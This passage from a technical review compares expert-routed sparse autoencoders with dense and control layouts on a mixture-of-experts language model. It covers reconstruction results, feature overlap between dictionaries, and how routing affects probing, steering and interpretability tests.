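| NR-SAE | Expert | 128 | 512 | 4,096 |
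| Wide control | Router rank | 8 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Narrow control | Router rank | 8 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Shuffled control | Expert, reshuffled for each text sequence | 128 | 512 | 4,096 |

The wide and narrow controls assign each of the eight selected experts to a bank by its rank. The first bank handles the output of the expert with the largest router weight, the second handles the next, and so on. The wide control stores as many latents as NR-SAE but scores 16 times as many. The narrow control scores as many latents as NR-SAE but stores only 4,096. The shuffled control has the same architecture as NR-SAE, but the pairing of experts with banks changes with every sequence, so no bank can adapt to a particular expert.

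### Results after ten million tokens

The table below gives the fraction of variance explained, averaged over three training runs, and each control's rise in unexplained variance compared with NR-SAE.

| Layout | SAE | Rise in unexplained variance | Transcoder | Rise in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 0.518 | | 0.432 | |
| Wide control | 0.481 | 8% | 0.347 | 15% |
| Narrow control | 0.458 | 12% | 0.371 | 11% |
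| Shuffled control | 0.387 | 27% | 0.118 | 55% |

NR-SAE's worst run beat the best run of every control, both as an SAE and as a transcoder. Its smallest lead was 0.038 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.040), over the wide control in reconstruction. That interval mostly reflects variation between text sequences, since there were only three runs.

The large gap to the shuffled transcoder is the least informative. The order of the experts depends on the token's activation, so in the wide and narrow controls a bank's input carries some information about which expert the bank has to predict. In the shuffled transcoder it carries none, because the shuffling is unrelated to the input. The shuffled transcoder's low score shows that a bank needs a consistent set of targets, but another consistent way of dividing the targets might work as well as dividing them by expert.

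The wide control has another handicap: the same expert can rank first for one token and fifth for another, so several rank banks need latents for its outputs. If every expert appeared at every rank and the experts shared no latents, each bank would have only 64 latents per expert, compared with 512 in NR-SAE. Applying a single dictionary of 65,536 latents to each of the eight outputs would avoid this repetition. Bistras and Johnson did not train such a dictionary, which would take about 1.5 billion multiplications per token, 128 times as many as NR-SAE.

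Training was short as well. Ten million tokens provide 80 million expert outputs, or 625,000 per bank in NR-SAE if the load is even. The average latent is then active at most about 4,900 times, compared with roughly 267,000 times in Mudide and colleagues' eight-expert Switch SAE. The wide control has the same average, but the narrow control's latents are active up to 16 times as often, which may be why the narrow transcoder beat the wide one despite storing far fewer latents. Longer training could help the wide control catch up, but NR-SAE's lead over it in reconstruction grew during the run, from about 0.028 after two million tokens to 0.037 after five million and 0.038 at the end.

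### Naming the expert also names a subspace

Some of NR-SAE's advantage may come from the shape of the experts' weight matrices. Each expert in Gemma 4 outputs a weighted sum of 704 fixed vectors, one for each of its hidden neurons, so its 2,816-dimensional output always lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions. Bistras and Johnson point out that a bank that handles only one expert can keep all its latents in that expert's subspace, whatever the expert has learned.

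This could be a large advantage. If the subspaces were randomly oriented, a direction from one expert's subspace would have, on average, only a quarter of its squared length inside another's. Latents that suited one expert would then reconstruct the others poorly. The real subspaces are not random, and they have to overlap, because 2,816 dimensions have room for only four perpendicular 704-dimensional subspaces. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the lead this explains.

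An expert's average output could give NR-SAE another advantage. If it differs from the mean shared by all experts, that expert's bank can use a latent to represent the difference. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) reports other measurements in which the average outputs span an effective number of dimensions that is at most 63% to 65% of the number of experts. Those averages are therefore partly redundant but far from identical. Predicting each expert's own average output, with no latents, would show how much variance these averages account for in Gemma 4.

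A stronger baseline would use the expert's own neurons as a dictionary and keep the four that contribute most to each output. It needs no training, but it doesn't match NR-SAE exactly, because it chooses from 704 neurons instead of 512 latents and can give them negative values. Bistras and Johnson propose this test but have not run it. Other work suggests the baseline would be competitive. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron of the best expert often detected a concept nearly as well as a larger group of neurons. Single neurons in dense models did considerably worse.

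### Do experts divide the features between them?

Expert identity is a good way to choose a bank if each feature comes mainly from one or a few experts. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs with about a million latents on the summed expert outputs at each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also activates 8 of 128 experts. The SAEs had no information about which experts had run. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could split each active latent's score exactly into the experts' contributions and a bias.

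An expert counts as dominating a latent if it provides at least 20% of the latent's positive contributions, averaged over a large body of text. Between 57% and 62% of the latents had exactly one dominating expert. The experts also had recognisable subjects. For one expert, 87% of the sampled latents concerned Java development, compared with 2% of latents sampled from the other experts.

The division was incomplete, however, because between 23% and 36% of the latents had two dominating experts. An NR-SAE might need a copy of each of these latents in two banks. Because the threshold is only 20%, a latent with one dominating expert can still receive most of its score from others. Qwen's experts write into limited subspaces too, so some latents may be tied to one expert as much by geometry as by meaning.

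A bank can be useful even if its expert handles more than one subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 SAE latents that best predicted the selection of each expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and grouped them by meaning. On average, an expert's latents fell into 11.3 of about 50 groups, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. The experts therefore handled mixtures of largely unrelated features. A bank can store such a mixture if the list of features is short enough, and unrelated features rarely occur together, so they seldom compete for the four active places.

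Features that many experts share are more of a problem. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for the neurons that matter most in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. In six models, 13% to 23% of a layer's experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons specific to a given subject. The remaining neurons were in other experts, and the experts that held most of a subject's neurons also served other subjects.

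Two studies of Gemma 4 suggest that its experts receive almost the same kinds of input, by a linear measure, but are not interchangeable. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, described each expert by the main directions of the vectors that the router sends to it. At layer 15, the selected experts' directions left 13.0% of the variation in a token's vector unexplained, compared with 13.2% for other experts with similar loads. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which choosing experts at random raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2,436%, while keeping the router's choices but weighting them equally raised it by only 34.4%.

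Both results can be true, because experts with similar inputs can compute very different outputs. If they do so at this layer, NR-SAE's advantage there probably comes more from how each expert transforms its input than from the kinds of tokens it receives.

### Fewer scores but more time

NR-SAE scores one sixteenth as many latents as the wide control, but it did not train faster. It used 1.10 to 1.12 times as much chip time as the control in SAE training and 1.10 to 1.16 times as much in transcoder training, on accelerators of the same generation. Chip time covers the training loop, including time spent waiting for data, but not compilation or evaluation.

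Both layouts have about 369 million encoder and decoder weights for the optimiser to update. NR-SAE also splits each batch among 128 banks instead of eight, which leaves about 1,024 expert outputs per bank instead of 16,384. Bistras and Johnson suspect that training is no faster because of the optimiser, the sorting of outputs into banks and the small matrix multiplications, as with other routed SAEs, but they did not complete a profile that could identify the cause. Faster code might change the result, but for now NR-SAE improves reconstruction at a given number of scored latents without saving training time.

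### A learned router and other missing tests

The most important missing comparison is with a learned router that chooses among the same 128 banks. Choosing a bank for each of the eight expert outputs would add about 2.9 million multiplications per token, a quarter of the number NR-SAE uses to score latents. A learned router could send similar outputs from different experts to the same bank. In Qwen, for example, Zhuo and colleagues found two experts that both dealt with punctuation. If the learned router reconstructed no better, the language model's own router would be the obvious choice, because using it requires no extra computation. If the learned router did better, dividing the dictionary by expert would be convenient but not the best option available.

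Bistras and Johnson also did not test interpretability, duplicates or the effect on the language model's loss. The effect on loss matters because accurate reconstructions of single experts don't guarantee an accurate sum. For example, if two weighted outputs have values of 1.0 and −0.9 in some direction, their sum is 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in either output is small compared with that output but as large as the sum.

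The evaluation may also favour NR-SAE slightly. Bistras and Johnson used the same evaluation text while developing the rule that selects active latents, and they knew NR-SAE's results when they trained the controls. Retraining all four layouts and testing them on new text would remove both problems.

The experiment covers one sparsity level and one layer, layer 15, which may not be typical. Tian and colleagues also examined layers 8 and 26 of Gemma 4. At those layers, other experts' directions left 12% and 22% more variation unexplained than the selected experts' directions did, compared with about 1% more at layer 15. If banks benefit when experts receive distinct inputs, NR-SAE could have a larger lead at layers 8 and 26.

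## Does routing change which features are learned?

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents, so reconstruction error can't show whether routing changes what an SAE learns. Routing could affect the directions in the dictionary, the inputs on which the latents are active, or how easily people can interpret the latents. These effects need separate tests, because a latent can have the right direction for a feature but be inactive on most inputs where the feature occurs, and people can find two quite different dictionaries equally easy to interpret.

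### One direction, several detectors

Mudide and colleagues drew t-SNE maps of a Switch SAE with about 65,000 latents and eight experts. The encoder rows clustered by expert, while the decoder columns were more spread out and formed no clear clusters. The encoder clusters show that the experts detect features in different ways, but not that each expert learned its own group of features, because the dictionary's directions are in the decoder columns.

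This can happen because a detector must not respond to the other features in the activations it receives. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0, 0). The activations sent to expert 1 also contain feature B, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), while those sent to expert 2 contain feature C instead, with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both experts can use (1, 0, 0) as the decoder column for A. But if they also used it as the encoder row, B or C alone would produce a score of 0.6. Each expert therefore needs an encoder row that cancels the other feature in its own activations.

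| SAE or expert | Encoder row for A | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (1, −0.75, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Expert 2 | (1, 0, −0.75) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dense SAE | (1, −0.75, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two experts' rows have a cosine similarity of only 0.64, although their decoder columns are identical.

An expert's encoder rows may cluster because of how SAEs train. With plain gradient descent, each activation moves an active latent's encoder row along the expert's input and its decoder column along the remaining reconstruction error. The router selects by direction, so an expert's inputs share a component that can build up in all its encoder rows. Less of this component should reach the decoder columns, because a trained expert leaves little of it in the error. If this is right, subtracting each expert's average encoder row and redrawing the map should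 make the clusters much weaker.

### How much do two dense dictionaries differ?

A researcher could test whether routing changes the directions by matching a routed SAE's decoder columns to those of a dense SAE and counting the latents without a counterpart. But the count means little on its own, because two dense SAEs also differ if they are initialized with different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

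Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their latents. They saw the same data in the same order and differed only in random seed. The Hungarian algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the share was 30%. Even across more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of eight others.

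A Switch SAE that shared 40% of its latents with a dense SAE would therefore not be evidence that routing changes which features are learned. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap was lower in wider SAEs and at larger $k$, and higher after longer training. A FLOP-matched Switch SAE is wider than the dense SAE it is compared with and trains each latent on fewer examples, so the two should overlap less even if routing has no effect of its own.

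Comparing two Switch SAEs with different seeds would help separate these effects. Suppose two dense SAEs share 42% of their latents and two Switch SAEs share 40%, but a Switch SAE and a dense SAE share only 15%. Each design would then reliably find features that the other misses. If the two Switch SAEs also shared only 15%, it would be more likely that Switch SAEs vary more from run to run than dense SAEs do.

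The matching rule would need two changes. First, it should match each latent to its nearest neighbour, because one-to-one matching would treat extra copies as new features. If a Switch SAE has 16 copies of a latent that a dense SAE has once, only one of them can be matched to it. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same results with either method, but their SAEs had no experts to create copies. Second, the rule should ignore the encoder rows. In the toy case, the encoder rows for A in experts 1 and 2 fail the 0.7 threshold even though both latents write the same direction.

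As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It may matter which latents go unmatched, as well as how many. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare details of spelling or wording. They tended to lie in subspaces that did reappear, so different runs may describe the same part of the activation space with different sets of directions.

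A sharper test of routing would be to train several dense SAEs, keep only the latents that appear in all of them, and look for these in several Switch SAEs. If the Switch SAEs regularly lacked some of these latents, the random seed would be an unlikely explanation.

### What can a routed latent represent?

There are theoretical reasons to expect some difference. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an encoder's design limits which features it can find. In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on all inputs on one side of a flat boundary, which suits features that such a boundary can separate from the rest. In a TopK SAE, latents compete, so each is active on a union of pyramid-shaped regions, which suits features that differ in angle. A fixed $k$ also assumes that all features have the same number of dimensions.

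The same reasoning extends to a Switch SAE. The activations that go to one expert form a cone with its tip at the router's bias, and every receptive field in that expert has to fit inside the cone. If a feature such as the past tense occurs in several cones, no single latent can cover it. Routing could also make some features easier to represent. If the router sends text about technology to one expert and recipes to another, the second expert can have a latent for apples that doesn't have to exclude the company Apple. What the latent detects would then depend partly on the router, so the latent's encoder row alone would be a poor guide to it.

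*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* shows that routing changed what toy networks represented, but the analogy to SAEs is distant because these networks compress features into a few dimensions, while an SAE spreads them over a large dictionary. With 20 features, a dense network with six hidden dimensions represented ten, while a network of three experts with two dimensions each represented eight. With two features and one dimension, the dense network failed to represent one of the features when both were common. A version with two experts preserved that feature much better, though it had twice as many dimensions in total.

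#### Mixed directions

A small expert may also learn a blend of several features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that correlated features break narrow SAEs, and each expert is a narrow SAE. In the earlier toy case with one latent per expert, the best single direction for expert 1 mixed two features.

Mixing makes decoder columns more alike. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for an SAE whose latents each represent a feature of their own plus some of a common feature, with all the features perpendicular. If every column contains $a$ parts of the common feature to one part of its own, the cosine similarity between any two columns is

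$$\frac{a^2}{1 + a^2}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ the similarity is 0.2, so mixing could account for some of the higher average similarity in Switch SAEs. A similarity of 0.9, the threshold for duplicates, would require $a = 3$, and the common feature would then dominate every column. Mixing is therefore a less plausible explanation for the closest matches.

A matching test could miss a real change in the dictionary. With a threshold of 0.7, it would count a column with $a = 0.5$ as the same as the pure feature, because their similarity is 0.89.

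### Present in the text but not active

Because latents in closed experts count as zero, a latent can be silent even when its feature is present.

Suppose a feature's occurrences are spread evenly over 16 experts, and ten of those experts hold a copy of it. Together, the ten copies can be active on at most 10/16, or 62.5%, of the occurrences. The actual share may be lower because a copy must also be among the top $k$ latents in its expert. A researcher who knows of only one copy will see at most 6.25% of the occurrences. Fewer copies can cover more occurrences if the router groups them. For example, five copies could cover up to 80% if the router sent 80% of the occurrences to their experts.

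Opening several experts reduces the problem. If a router opened two of the 16 experts at random instead of one, the chance of missing all ten copies would fall from 37.5% to 12.5%. A trained router could do better by learning which expert to open for each feature.

Dense SAEs also have gaps, caused by feature absorption, but a dense SAE still scores the absorbed feature's latent. A Switch SAE doesn't score latents in experts that the router didn't select. Data from a Switch SAE should therefore include which expert the router selected, so that researchers can tell a low score from a missing one.

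A closed bank is easier to interpret in NR-SAE because it means the language model did not run the corresponding expert, so there was no output to describe. A feature from that bank could still be present in another expert's output or in the residual stream.

### Probing, steering and circuit tracing

Mudide and colleagues did not test their SAEs on practical tasks, and they warn that duplicates might complicate steering and circuit discovery. The gaps in activity could also interfere with other uses.

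In sparse probing, researchers look for one or a few latents that identify a concept. Suppose half of the test tokens contain the concept and a dense latent detects it perfectly. In a Switch SAE, a latent that is perfect on the tokens its expert receives would detect only 6.25% of the positive cases if the router spread them evenly over 16 experts. Its accuracy would be 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten copies in different experts would together reach 81%. The loss would be smaller if the router sent the positive cases to fewer experts, or if the probe pooled latent activations over a whole passage. If a passage contained ten independently routed occurrences of the concept, a given expert would receive at least one of them about 48% of the time.

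To detect a known feature, the researcher could ignore the router and apply that feature's encoder row to every activation, which takes only $d$ multiplications per token. But the row may give false positives on activations routed to other experts. In the toy case, expert 1's detector for A scores 0.6 on C, because expert 1 was never trained to ignore C.

Interventions that depend on a latent being active have the same gaps. The unlearning test in *SAEBench* sets selected latents to negative values whenever they activate, then checks whether the language model answers fewer questions about dangerous biology correctly while keeping its general knowledge. In a Switch SAE, this would do nothing on tokens routed to an expert with no selected latents. Copies of a feature might also be harder to select, because the test chooses latents by comparing how often they are active in biology texts and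 in ordinary ones. If a feature occurs on 8% of biology tokens and the router spreads those tokens evenly over 16 experts, each copy is active on only 0.5% of biology tokens, and a frequency cutoff could exclude it.

Steering by adding a decoder column directly to the activation avoids this problem, because the latent doesn't have to be active. Any close copy of the column would have almost the same effect. Checking the result with the same SAE could be confusing, though, because adding the column also changes the router's logits. The steered activation may then go to another expert, which doesn't compute the original latent.

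Circuit tracing follows how features in one part of a language model affect features in another part or the model's output. Routing can split one feature into several nodes, each with only some of the feature's connections. It also makes pairs of prompts harder to compare, because changing one word can send an activation to a different expert, which changes all of its active latents even if most of its features stay the same. A researcher could merge latents with similar decoder columns into one node, but this risks merging variants that behave differently.

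As of October 2026, no later tests of a Switch SAE on these tasks appear to have been published. Bistras and Johnson say they have not shown causal control or downstream benefit for NR-SAE. The nearest evidence is the hierarchical SAE's lower absorption, but the broad latents in that test are in a dense top level, so routing never skips them.

### Can people interpret the latents equally well?

Mudide and colleagues tested interpretability with a detection test on 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. As in the later test of Scale SAE, a language model acted as judge. Here it used a written explanation of each latent to predict whether the latent would be active on other passages. Some of these passages activated the latent to varying degrees, and the others were random passages on which it was inactive. The true positive rate is the share of the active cases the judge identified correctly,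 and the true negative rate is the corresponding share of the inactive cases.

FLOP-matched Switch SAEs scored about as well as TopK SAEs. Width-matched Switch SAEs had a higher true positive rate but a lower true negative rate, meaning the judge more often predicted that a latent was active, including on passages where it was inactive.

Despite their similar scores, the SAEs may have learned different features. Paulo and Belrose also used a detection test. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many latents that appeared in only one SAE also had good explanations. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated.

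#### Why the width-matched SAEs had more false alarms

Mudide and colleagues suggest that width-matched SAEs tend to duplicate frequent features, which may be both easier to detect and more likely to produce false positives. This would fit the results, but close duplicates make up only 5% to 10% of the latents, or about 50 to 100 in a random sample of 1,000. Their true negative rate would have to be 20 to 40 percentage points below that of the other latents to lower the average by two points.

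The gaps in activity are another possible cause. If an explanation correctly describes a latent's feature and a passage contains that feature, the judge will predict that the latent is active. But if the router chose a different expert, the latent was inactive, and the test counts the judge's correct reading of the text as a false positive.

The size of this effect depends on how common a latent's feature is in activations routed to other experts. The table below shows the extreme case at $k = 64$, where an average latent's feature is equally common in every expert's activations and the latent is always active when its expert receives an activation containing the feature.

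| Layout | Tokens on which the latent is active | Tokens that contain the feature | Inactive tokens that contain the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 24,576 latents | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0% |
| 16 experts, width-matched | 0.26% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 128 experts, width-matched | 0.26% | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 8 experts, FLOP-matched | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.23% |

Even a perfect explanation would produce false alarms at the rates in the last column. The effect is negligible for the FLOP-matched SAE but could be large for the width-matched ones, which matches the pattern Mudide and colleagues found. The table can't predict the actual rates, because real features are less evenly spread and the test used passages instead of single tokens. The gaps also don't explain why the true positive rate rose.

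Broader latents could explain both changes. With 128 experts, a third of the open expert's latents are active at a time, so many of them probably respond to loose mixtures of features. A vague explanation such as "words in formal writing" would lead the judge to predict more often that the latent was active, whether or not it was. That would be a real loss of interpretability, whereas a false alarm caused by a closed expert is a flaw in the test.

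*Beyond Redundancy* reports higher interpretability scores for Scale SAE, including on passages where the latent was inactive. These scores are consistent with either account, because activating more experts should close some of the gaps but also lets the SAE choose from a wider range of latents.

Repeating the detection test on a width-matched Switch SAE, with inactive passages drawn only from text that the router had sent to the latent's own expert, would help distinguish the two explanations. Closed experts would be the likely cause if the extra false alarms disappeared, but if they remained, the latents themselves would be harder to interpret.
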